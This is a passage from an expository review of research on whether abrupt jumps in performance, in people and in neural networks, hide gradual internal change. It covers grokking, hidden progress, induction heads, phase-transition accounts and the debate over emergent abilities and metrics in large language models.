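The experiment shows that an abrupt improvement is not enough to show that a person has a separate mechanism for insight. The networks improved abruptly, after unpredictable delays and only in some cases, with one simple learning rule that stayed the same throughout. Some psychologists have argued from the same three features in people that a special process must be at work.

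The model is much weaker evidence that people do learn this way. The researchers chose the learning rate to match people's average speed but set the strength of the penalty arbitrarily. A stronger penalty made switches rarer and later, so the close match between 46.5% and 49.5% depends on that choice. Nobody has measured anything like the gates in the participants, though the colour signal that Schuck and colleagues found in the frontal cortex before a switch would fit a gradual build-up.

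The steps were also larger than the phrase "gradual learning" suggests. With a colour weight of 1.2, a single hard trial could move the gate by more than 0.1, and the gate's final value averaged only 0.7. A handful of trials could therefore open it most of the way.

Larger networks fitted the human results less well. With a hidden layer of 48 units between the inputs and the output, only 18.2% of the networks switched under the constant penalty. Under the weakening penalty, 51 of 99 switched, which is closer to the human figure, and with no penalty 78 did. The constant penalty still gave the widest range of delays. But if the penalty that best matches the human share of switchers differs between the small and larger networks, we can't tell from the human data which penalty, if either, resembles something in the brain.

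Some people also switched without the feedback that the networks relied on. In a further experiment, the researchers stopped telling people whether each answer was right and made the motion on the hardest trials completely random, and about a fifth of the people still switched abruptly. The network's learning rule needs the right answer on every trial, so it could not run on this version unchanged. The network might still learn if its own confident outputs for motion on easy trials were used as the right answers, but the researchers did not test this. People may instead have noticed the colours, guessed that they mattered and checked, which this network cannot do.

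One similarity between the networks and people does support the model. Networks that later switched had been worse on the hard trials while colour was still random (58% correct, against 64% for the others), perhaps because larger errors produce larger changes to the colour gate. People who later switched had also been slightly worse (59% against 62%), though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), which a larger experiment could check.

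*What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) argues against the general comparison. Animals often learn a completely new rule in only a couple of trials, with a sudden jump in performance, which the paper considers hard to reconcile with how engineers train networks. The dot task doesn't answer this objection, because people and networks both had, on average, well over 100 trials in which changes could build up unseen. Two trials leave very little time for that, so gradual build-up could explain the animals' jump only if they had learned most of what they needed beforehand.

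Löwe and colleagues do not claim that their networks felt anything, and they say that current machines lack the self-awareness that an aha moment requires. They suggest that in people, gradual learning might produce a jump in performance, which then produces the feeling, the reverse of the usual order. The three people in Schuck and colleagues' second experiment who noticed the colour rule only because they were already following it fit this suggestion, but neither study asked people to report an aha experience at the moment they switched.

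## What changes inside a network before its test performance jumps

In the two-weight example, anyone who can read the weights can predict the rise. A useful network has far more weights, and nobody knows in advance which combination of them to watch. Much of the search for such a combination has focused on grokking, in which a network's performance on unseen examples improves steeply long after it has fitted its training examples.

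### Clock arithmetic

The first networks known to grok were learning arithmetic, some of which works like a clock. On a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, adding 4 to 3 goes past 4 and ends at 2. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 5. Suppose a network trains on 15 of the 25 possible sums. It receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, so the input doesn't show that 3 comes just before 4. The network can get all 15 right by storing each answer separately, but to get the other ten right, it has to learn something about how the clock works.

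In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on tables like this. The networks had two layers and about 400,000 weights. In the best-known run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Accuracy on that half was nearly perfect within 1,000 updates. Accuracy on the other half hardly moved for 100,000 updates and was nearly perfect only after close to a million. The improvement took several times as long as the wait, but it looks sudden on the published graph because the time axis is marked in powers of ten.

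The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. When networks trained on 25% to 30% of the entries in a table of ways to rearrange five objects, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median delay by 40% to 50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together, so there was no grokking. On some tables, the networks never generalised. On one of these, they only memorised the training entries, even when given 95% of the table.

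### A working method beneath a flat score

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network gets its answers. The network was a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. It soon got every training sum right, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

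The finished network adds numbers by rotation. On the five-hour clock, each hour is 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. Together they make 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144, and 144 degrees is the position of 2. The network does this in three steps:

1. It converts each number into the sine and cosine of an angle.
2. It multiplies these together to get the sine and cosine of the combined angle, using identities such as $\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$.
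3. It gives each possible answer $c$ a score, which is highest when $c$ has the same angle as the sum.

For the numbers $a$ and $b$ on a clock with $P$ hours, the score is

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{P}(a+b-c)\right),$$

where the frequency $k$ sets how far round the circle one hour goes. For 3 + 4 on the small clock, with $k=1$, the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81.

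On a clock with 113 hours, one frequency isn't enough to separate the right answer clearly from every wrong one. At frequency 14, an answer that is too high by 8 is almost exactly one full turn away from the right answer, so it scores 0.998 when the right answer scores 1. The same wrong answer scores −0.99 at frequency 35. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the answer that is too high by 8 scores about 1.4.

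Nanda and colleagues tested this description by altering the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network works by rotation, since the description let them correctly identify which parts of the scores the network didn't need.

They then applied two progress measures, which change steadily while test performance stays flat, to the earlier checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they split the network's scores into waves of different frequencies, as a chord can be split into notes. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept. It falls once the rotation method begins to work, even if other parts of the network still spoil the answers. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums when those five frequencies are removed. It rises as the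 network comes to depend on rotation for sums it used to answer from memory.

| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | begins to fall | rises | stays flat |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

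Most of the method was therefore in place before the test loss fell. The memorised answers caused the delay because they still added misleading scores to unseen sums. Training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each update. The rotation method fits the training sums with smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay gradually removed what the network had memorised.

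This could make accuracy jump. Suppose rotation puts the right answer 5 points ahead, but leftover memories add errors of 10 points to unseen sums, so the network gets most of those sums wrong. If the errors shrink steadily to 4 points, the network gets all the sums right, and most of the change in accuracy comes as the errors fall below the 5-point lead.

This is the best evidence that steady progress can underlie a jump. However, the researchers needed the finished network to choose the five frequencies, so the measures can track progress only in hindsight. They also say they can't predict when a jump will come. Some changes inside the network were uneven too. The total size of the weights fell more steeply during clean-up than before, and the weights became concentrated on a few frequencies quite abruptly.

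Clean-up by weight decay can't explain every case. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained never grokked without weight decay or a similar restraint, but the best-known run by Power and colleagues had no weight decay. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) gives a more general explanation based on the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low whenever the weights are above a certain size, but test loss is low only in a middle range. A network whose weights are too large can therefore fit its training examples quickly and generalise only once the weights have shrunk. Using this explanation, Liu and colleagues produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. The delay therefore depends on the training setup as well as the task.

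### Hidden progress without memorising

A network can also make hidden progress when it has no fixed set of examples to memorise. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) gave networks strings of values, each either 1 or −1. The right answer was the product of a few of those values, and the network had to learn which ones. If three of 50 values matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. Knowing two of the three doesn't help, because the third makes the product 1 or −1 equally often. Most of the experiments used new examples for every update, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising earlier ones.

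Most networks performed at chance for a long time and then learned quickly. Their learning times were evidence against a random search for the right combination, because random search sometimes succeeds early. If each try had one chance in 19,600 of being right, half of the runs would succeed within about 13,600 tries, and one in 20 within about 1,000. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and found no such early successes. When they restarted training from the same initial weights with different examples, the learning time hardly changed, so it depended mostly on the initial weights.

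The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while the networks' error stayed flat. Unlike restricted loss, this measure can be calculated without knowing the solution. The researchers attribute the growth to the average update at the start, which pushes the weights of the relevant inputs slightly differently from those of the irrelevant ones. Training then amplifies the difference. They proved that some simplified networks learn this way, including one whose error is at least 49% for nearly all the time before it succeeds.

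In two of the designs tested, error fell in roughly a straight line from the beginning, with no flat stretch. So even a task that gives no credit for partial knowledge doesn't have to produce a jump.

### A component that forms quickly

Some of a language model's internal mechanisms can form within a short period of training. Transformers contain attention heads, which use earlier parts of a text to predict what comes next. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "Dursley" has appeared earlier in a text and the model reaches "Durs" again, the head finds the earlier "Durs" and makes "ley" more likely. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each token (a piece of text) a record of the token before it. The induction head then finds tokens whose record matches the current token. A standard transformer with one layer can't do this because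 the two heads must be in different layers.

For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how well a model used earlier text by how much lower its loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, then rose to roughly 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, which covered perhaps 1% to 2% of training for the larger models. The change was large enough to show as a bump in the overall loss.

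In small models, there is good evidence that induction heads caused the improvement. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one layer was enough to form an induction head, one-layer models showed the improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier. Removing induction heads from small trained models greatly reduced how much they benefited from earlier text. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the heads and the improvement appeared at about the same time. The researchers had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, which may be too few to show whether one came before the other.

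The studies of induction heads measured something different from Nanda and colleagues' study, so the fast formation of these heads doesn't necessarily contradict the steady progress in Nanda's network. Olsson and colleagues scored each head on how well it already did its job. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) used a similar score, how much more attention a head gives to the right earlier item than to the wrong one, and found that it changed together with the loss. Neither score shows whether the weights behind the head had been moving towards that job for some time. The earlier head's records and the head that reads them are useless without each other, which is the same mutual dependence that produced the long wait in the two-weight network.

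A simplified model gives this idea some support. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that training changes the model's weights only within 19 independent directions. In the paper's experiments, just three of these accounted for the emergence of an induction head. The time until the head emerges grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long. Researchers who know those three directions could check whether the weights move along them before the head starts to work.

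### Two competing states

Some physicists think that certain jumps in test performance are first-order phase transitions, like water turning to steam. At normal pressure, water is liquid at 99°C and vapour at 101°C, and it doesn't settle at a uniform density in between at any temperature. In a first-order transition, a small change in conditions changes which of two distinct states is favoured. At the transition point, both states can exist together, as steam and droplets do.

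In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) found a first-order phase transition in two-layer networks. They trained networks, the smallest with 700 hidden units, to learn a target that combined a simple linear part with a harder cubic part. They added random noise to the training and continued until the networks settled into a stable pattern of fluctuation. They repeated this at different noise levels and measured how closely each hidden unit's weights lined up with the target.

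At high noise, all the units fluctuated around zero alignment. When the noise parameter fell to about 0.18, a second group appeared that was almost fully aligned, and the networks began to learn the cubic part. Rubin and colleagues compare the aligned units to droplets forming in vapour. They also applied the theory to addition modulo 401, solving the theory's equations numerically instead of training networks. In these solutions, the two groups coexisted while the noise parameter fell from about 0.227 to 0.175, and the error fell by 30% over that range.

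This is good evidence for separate states in single units, but not for how a single training run unfolds. Each point on their curve represents a different set of fully trained networks, so the jump occurs as noise changes, not over training time. The transition is also perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinitely large networks, and the main calculation leaves out the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking. Ersoy and Wiesner report that Zhang and colleagues have since challenged the account, finding no barrier between the states and proposing instead a slow settling like that of glass.

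### Escape by noise

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, do describe a switch that happens over time. Imagine a ball in a shallow valley with a deeper one beyond a ridge. If the ground is still, the ball stays where it is, but if the ground shakes, it will eventually get over the ridge. Training shakes a network because each update uses a small random batch of examples. The shaking is weaker with larger batches, which average out more of the randomness, and with a lower learning rate, which makes the steps smaller. The theory predicts a typical waiting time $\tau$ of

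$$\ln \tau = \ln \tau_0 + C\,\frac{B}{\eta},$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\tau_0$ and $C$ are constants. The wait is extremely sensitive to these settings. If halving the learning rate once makes the wait 10 times longer, halving it again makes it 100 times longer still.

In one experiment, researchers trained a linear network with three layers of weights and only 170 parameters, or adjustable numbers, to learn two patterns. They first penalized large weights so strongly that the network lost the weaker pattern, then relaxed the penalty enough for the network to hold both. The network went about 5,500 more passes through the data without the weaker pattern, then acquired it abruptly. A network that began with ordinary random weights needed about ten passes.

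The waiting times at five learning rates fitted the predicted line closely, with 99.1% of the variation in $\ln\tau$ explained. This is weaker evidence for a ridge than it may seem, because a network that moved steadily, with no ridge to cross, would also take longer at a lower learning rate. If its wait were inversely proportional to the learning rate, the same straight line would explain about 91% of the variation at those five settings. The batch size was 64 throughout, so the formula's predicted effect of batch size remains untested.

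The theory also has a problem. In the version of the loss formula that matches the paper's observed thresholds, the loss at the penalty used in the test is slightly lower without the second pattern (0.320) than with it (0.340). By that calculation, the network was not escaping to a better state.

In another experiment, a trapped network with 25 training examples reached low training error long before low test error, the usual grokking pattern. Ersoy and Wiesner put their networks in the trap deliberately, so they show that noise-driven escape can look like grokking, but not that networks fall into such traps in ordinary training. They suggest that "grokking" may cover several mechanisms.

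### Gradients and generated text

Two papers from April 2026 look for a phase transition in the gradients, which training uses to adjust each weight. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) links all of a network's weights in an artificial graph. When a gradient is among the largest 10%, part of it spills over to neighbouring weights, which may then spill over in turn. Wang measures the size of these cascades in networks with different numbers of weights, $N$, and fits the largest as proportional to $N^D$. Random, unrelated gradients give a $D$ close to 1, which means that doubling the number of weights roughly doubles the largest cascade.

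Wang's networks had between 81 and 2,001 parameters and learned a task with four examples and no separate test set, so they did not grok in the usual sense. Around the time accuracy jumped, $D$ rose continuously from 0.90 to 1.20. In the second paper, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, transformers with 6,635 to 115,003 parameters did grok when trained on addition modulo 59, and $D$ fell from 1.12 to 0.92.

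Wang takes the crossing of 1 in both tasks as a sign of a shared critical state. But $D$ crosses 1 in opposite directions in the two tasks, and any quantity that moves from one side of 1 to the other must cross it, so this interpretation is hard to accept without a theory that predicts both directions. $D$ also doesn't describe any single network, because it comes from comparing networks of different sizes. The finding that the gradients changed gradually is more useful. In the second paper, 100 to 200 passes before the jump, runs that would grok already differed from runs that wouldn't.

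Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a sudden change in a 3.6-million-parameter model trained to generate Shakespearean text one character at a time. Around training passes 230 to 250, the average length of its correctly spelled words began to rise steeply, from about 1.5 letters towards 2.5, and misspelled forms started to disappear. The same pattern appeared in five runs with different random seeds, while the loss fell smoothly.

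But Hong and Hong measured the model's text, not its weights, and by default the model always chose the most likely next character. Suppose that after "yo" it gives a space a probability of 51% and "u" 49%. It will always write the space until the probability of "u" passes 50%, and then it will always write "you". A small, smooth change inside the model can therefore change its text abruptly, so this result doesn't show a sudden internal change.

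### Where the accounts conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because the two groups varied different things. Rubin and colleagues changed the noise and compared settled networks, while Nanda and colleagues followed a single network over time. Both can be right, just as water has a sharp boiling point even though a pan takes many minutes to boil dry. Also, in the theory of Rubin and colleagues, each unit is in one state or the other, but the output of the whole network can change gradually as more units join the aligned group.

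Steady progress and noise-driven escape are conflicting explanations of the wait before the jump. Under steady progress, the network gets closer to the solution during the wait, whereas under noise-driven escape, it may be no closer just before it switches than it was at the beginning. That would also limit how much warning anyone could get.

Evidence from networks with ordinary starting weights favours steady progress over a chance escape driven by noise. Nanda and colleagues used all the training examples in every update, so their network grokked without any batch noise. In the parity task of Barak and colleagues, learning times depended on the initial weights and hardly at all on the random examples. If learning had depended on a chance escape, the times would have varied widely, with some early successes, because the chance of escape is about the same at every moment.

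These results cover two artificial tasks, so they don't rule out that noise causes switches elsewhere. The colour networks of Löwe and colleagues switched only when their updates were noisy, although the noise helped by enlarging a weight before colour became useful. Whether noise triggers the formation of induction heads is still unknown. Researchers could investigate this by restarting a language model several times from a checkpoint shortly before the heads form, with the training text in a different order each time. If the heads always formed at nearly the same point, noise would be an unlikely cause.

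### Grokking in large-scale pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The model trains on most of the text only about once, so there is no small training set for it to fit first and generalise from later. Researchers looking for grokking in pretraining therefore have to define it differently.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports grokking in a model with 7 billion parameters, on tasks that include mathematical reasoning, code and common sense. The grokking is local, meaning that the model moves from memorising to generalising at different times for different groups of data. This fits Kangaslahti and colleagues' argument that a smooth overall loss can hide many separate breakthroughs. The paper also introduces two measures of the complexity of the pathways that examples take through the model, and proposes using them to track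 generalisation without test questions. That would extend progress measures to a network more than 10,000 times the size of the one in which Power and colleagues first saw grokking.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) studied grammar using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. For each pair, they found the shortest phrase that shows the contrast. They counted the pair as a training example if that phrase had appeared in the model's training text during the period they studied, and as a test example otherwise. Generalisation to the unseen phrases came late for all five grammatical phenomena. The link between the critical word and the word it depends on was concentrated in a few attention heads, which suggests that a small part of the model handles much of the processing.

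The delay could have a simpler cause. Phrases that don't appear in a large body of text are likely to be rarer, and perhaps harder, than those that do. A model might master them later even if it never memorised the others. Comparing seen and unseen phrases made of equally common words would help separate the two explanations.

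## What a jump in scores can show about a network's inside

Most reports of sudden jumps in AI abilities rely on test scores alone. A score depends on some quantity inside the network and on how the test converts that quantity into a number, so many different patterns of change inside the network can produce the same curve of scores.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives a simple version of the problem. A model of size $s$ has a continuous hidden score $Z_s$, and the test reports only how often that score exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

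$$A_s = P(Z_s > \tau).$$

Suppose the threshold is 50, and five models of increasing size have average hidden scores of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, with a standard deviation of 5. The hidden scores rise steadily, but the test results jump in the middle, at about 0%, 2%, 50%, 98% and 100%. Five other models with averages of 0, 40, 50, 60 and 100 would get practically the same results, so the test would not reveal the 40-point jumps in their hidden scores at each end.

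### When every step has to be right

Many tests mark an answer correct only if every part of it is right. If an answer needs ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
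| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 50% to 80% adds only 11 points to the score for whole answers, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds about 55. Someone who marks only whole answers would therefore see almost no progress during most of the improvement, and then a steep rise.

The calculation holds only if the steps are independent. If a model gets every step right on 80% of the problems and every step wrong on the rest, its step accuracy and its score for whole answers are both 80%. Real models probably fall between these two cases, since one mistake often leads to another.

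### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and it collects dozens of examples. On a test of short sums, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that its design might be the reason, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the suggested change of design.

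Each point on these graphs is a separate model. The graphs show that large models can do something that small ones can't, but not whether a large model learned it suddenly or slowly during its own training.

Wei and colleagues also noted that the scoring might be partly responsible for the jumps. On six of their tasks, the probability that small models assigned to the right answers rose even while their scores stayed near chance. But scores also improved abruptly on tasks where the model only has to choose a category, and compounding steps can't explain those improvements.

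Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. They tested four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only completely correct answers, performance on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens they would have to add, delete or change to correct each one, performance improved smoothly.

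They also gave the models more questions and found that even the smallest did better than chance. This is easy to miss with a short test. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will get none right on a 200-question test about 82% of the time, but will average ten right answers on a 10,000-question test.

This is good evidence that the smaller models had made partial progress. It is weaker evidence that the progress was smooth, because per-token accuracy could have risen steeply anywhere in the 26-fold gap between the two largest models, which had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

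Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests on which researchers had reported emergent abilities. Over 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two metrics: whether the model's answer exactly matched the correct one, and whether the model gave the correct option the highest probability. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and that the other metrics rarely showed jumps. This suggests that the two metrics' large share of the jumps isn't just due to how many tests used them.

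They judged this partly by an emergence score, which divides the total improvement by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes that the jumps "evaporate" and calls the score's cutoff of 100 very strict. Suppose four models score 0%, 1%, 2% and 60%. The total improvement is 60 points and the typical change is 1 point, so the emergence score is 60, which is below the cutoff even though most people would call the last step a jump.

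Multiple-choice scoring is also less likely to create a jump in a model's total score than in its mark on a single question. If the model's probability for the correct option rises from 24% to 26% while the strongest wrong option stays at 25%, its mark on that question goes from 0 to 1. But if the correct option takes the lead at different model sizes on different questions, the total score rises gradually. The total rises steeply only if this happens on many questions at about the same size, and the scoring method alone doesn't explain why it would.

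### Jumps that remain under a smoother metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same body of text. Models with the same pretraining loss did about equally well on 12 tests, regardless of size.

On eight of the tests, performance improved from the start. On the other four, it was no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU (a set of exam questions in 57 subjects), a similar Chinese set, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese.

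For the two exam sets, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models assigned to the correct option. This measure has no threshold, but it still stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. Scoring answers as right or wrong therefore can't explain the flat stretch.

Another continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve earlier. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. A model that is certain of one option out of four, but right only a quarter of the time, scores 1.5 on average. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in its guesses. Schaeffer and colleagues found that some of LaMDA's jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score. This result is weakened because a smooth improvement in the score doesn't necessarily mean that the model's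 knowledge is growing.

Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve more than a jump. Performance climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2, and how sudden the climb looks over a training run depends on how fast the loss is falling. The flat stretch before it doesn't show that the models had learned none of the answers. A model might have learned that Paris is the capital of France but be unable to link "Paris" to the letter B, so it would spread its probability over all four letters. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Snell and colleagues, who found that a little extra training can unlock abilities that smaller models have but can't use. The late rise might then come from learning one missing part, such as the answer format, rather than the whole ability.

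The philosopher Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the debate over metrics misses the point. In his view, a network's abilities are emergent because they come from many simple units working together and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single units. That may be true, but it doesn't show that abilities develop suddenly, because an ability could depend on the whole network in this way and still develop slowly.

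### Lucky and unlucky runs

A graph of performance against model size usually has one training run at each size. If some runs learn a skill and others don't, a jump can appear on the graph by chance.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks of each size, which differed only in their random seed. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs generally rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

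Suppose that a training run's chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five network sizes, and that successful runs score 90% while failed ones score 5%. The average score over many runs then rises in a straight line, from 13.5% to 30.5%, 47.5%, 64.5% and 81.5%. Yet a researcher who trains one network at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 90%. A second researcher using other random seeds may well find the jump at a different size.

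The networks still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously, so the metric doesn't explain the split. Size also mattered, since no single-layer network could handle the longer numbers, however wide it was. Successful runs first appeared quite abruptly once the networks had three layers, but most runs didn't succeed until the networks were larger. The size at which one run succeeds is therefore a poor estimate of the smallest size at which a network can learn the skill.

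Havlík cites experiments in which changing one starting weight by about one ten-billionth could affect a run's outcome as much as choosing new values for all the starting weights.

An average can also hide how networks vary. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both of two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. Only the first rule turns "the dog that can swim will bark" into "will the dog that can swim bark?" On such sentences, three-layer networks clustered around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. An average of 70% could mean that every network is inconsistent, or that 70% of them always follow the first rule and the rest always follow the second.

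Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, then trained it further on news mixed with exam questions from MMLU, using 80 random seeds for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the text, most models scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25% or more. Above 20%, they all scored around 25% or higher.

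Guessing gets 25% on these questions, and a model scores zero by not giving a valid option. The split was therefore mainly between models that had relearned the answer format and models that hadn't. This is good evidence that seeds can divide language models into groups, but little evidence on whether the models' knowledge or reasoning would divide in the same way. All 80 models shared most of their starting weights, so results might vary differently across complete training runs.

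None of these experiments shows how quickly a successful network learned, because Zhao and colleagues compared networks at the end of training. Two networks can end up very different even if both changed slowly. The colour networks of Löwe and colleagues also split into those that switched and those that didn't, but the ones that switched had started learning long before their answers improved.

### Steps inside a smooth curve

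A smooth curve doesn't rule out abrupt changes inside the network. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. It learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the $k$th quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, then the remaining loss after learning $n$ of them is roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$.

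This formula gives a smooth curve even if the network learns every quantum instantly. With $\alpha = 0.4$, learning ten times as many quanta removes about 60% of the remaining loss, but going from 100 quanta to 101 removes only 0.4%, too little to see on a graph.

Michaud and colleagues built a task that works this way by combining 500 versions of the kind of problem that Barak and colleagues used, in which the answer depends on a few relevant values among many irrelevant ones. The most common version appeared about 630 times as often as the hundredth most common. The loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the total loss fell smoothly. Networks often learn this type of problem in a single steep drop anyway, so the experiment shows that a smooth total can hide sudden drops, but not that this is common.

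Language models fit the idea less well. Michaud and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the Pythia family, recording how well each predicted about ten million tokens. The loss dropped at one particular size on some tokens, but on most it fell at several sizes. They explain this by saying that those tokens depend on several quanta. That explanation is hard to refute, since enough small steps can add up to something close to any gradual curve. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also note that some of the apparent steps could be noise, because they had only one run at each size.

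The smooth total can't show whether a network learns each skill suddenly or gradually. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) also divides prediction into many subtasks of unequal size and gets the same kind of curve, but its networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still draws on the quantization model to predict how much a larger model gains when new text is limited. Even if such predictions are accurate, they don't show that networks learn skills in steps.

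Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for the steps directly. They trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers and recorded the loss on each digit of 1,250 answers every 20 updates. When they grouped digits whose loss fell at similar times, the groups largely matched the digits' positions in the answer. The groups did not show when the network learned to carry, which it has to do in 457 + 268, for example, to get the first digit of the answer (4 + 2 + 1 = 7). Even in the group with the most carrying, only 51% of the digits needed it.

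Kangaslahti and colleagues then divided each change in the loss into parts. An update moves all the weights at once, but that movement has parts in separate directions, as a walk northeast has a northward and an eastward part. They estimated how much the movement in each direction changed the loss on each digit, then regrouped the digits. In the best of the new groups, 97% of the digits needed carrying. In some groups, the loss associated with one direction changed sharply while the ordinary loss curves were smooth. They found similar groups in a small model trained on English Wikipedia, including one for predicting "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

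The carrying group is good evidence that the method finds real skills that don't show in the overall loss. The evidence that these skills arrive abruptly is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues report hidden breakthroughs in 36% of the groups, but they locate a breakthrough at the point where a curve's rate of change increases most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. A steep fall in one direction can also be offset by a rise in another, so that the network's answers hardly change. The method also needs very frequent checkpoints, which take a lot of resources for large models.

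### Telling the cases apart

Researchers can test whether a metric created a jump by scoring the same answers in another way. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which researchers fit a curve to a continuous measure using only models below the jump, predict the model size at which the usual score should rise, and check the prediction. A break in the continuous measure itself would be evidence of a real discontinuity.

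However, a researcher who is free to choose the scale can make nearly any continuous rise look gentle or steep, so finding a smooth measure is not enough to show that the change was gradual. In the two-weight network, the output rose along a steep S-curve while its logarithm rose in almost a straight line for most of the wait. The researcher needs an independent reason to prefer one measure, for instance that the model works through ten steps.

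More frequent checkpoints show how long a rise in scores takes. Du and colleagues saved their models about every 43 billion tokens. In the study by Olsson and colleagues, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so checkpoints as far apart as Du's could miss the whole process. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows whether the jump is typical of the task or happened by chance in one run.

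These checks concern only behaviour. To learn what changed inside, researchers have to measure parts of the network and then alter them, as *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* does both to study how models represent who did what to whom in a sentence. It uses probes, which are simple programs that read information from a network's activity, and then disables neurons. Disabling neurons is needed to show that the information matters, because a probe can find information that the network never uses. Researchers would have to repeat both steps at checkpoints before, during and after a jump to show how fast the change was.

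The small models studied by Olsson and colleagues come closest to passing all these tests, but the weights behind their induction heads may have been changing for some time before the heads began to work.

### How far the human evidence carries over

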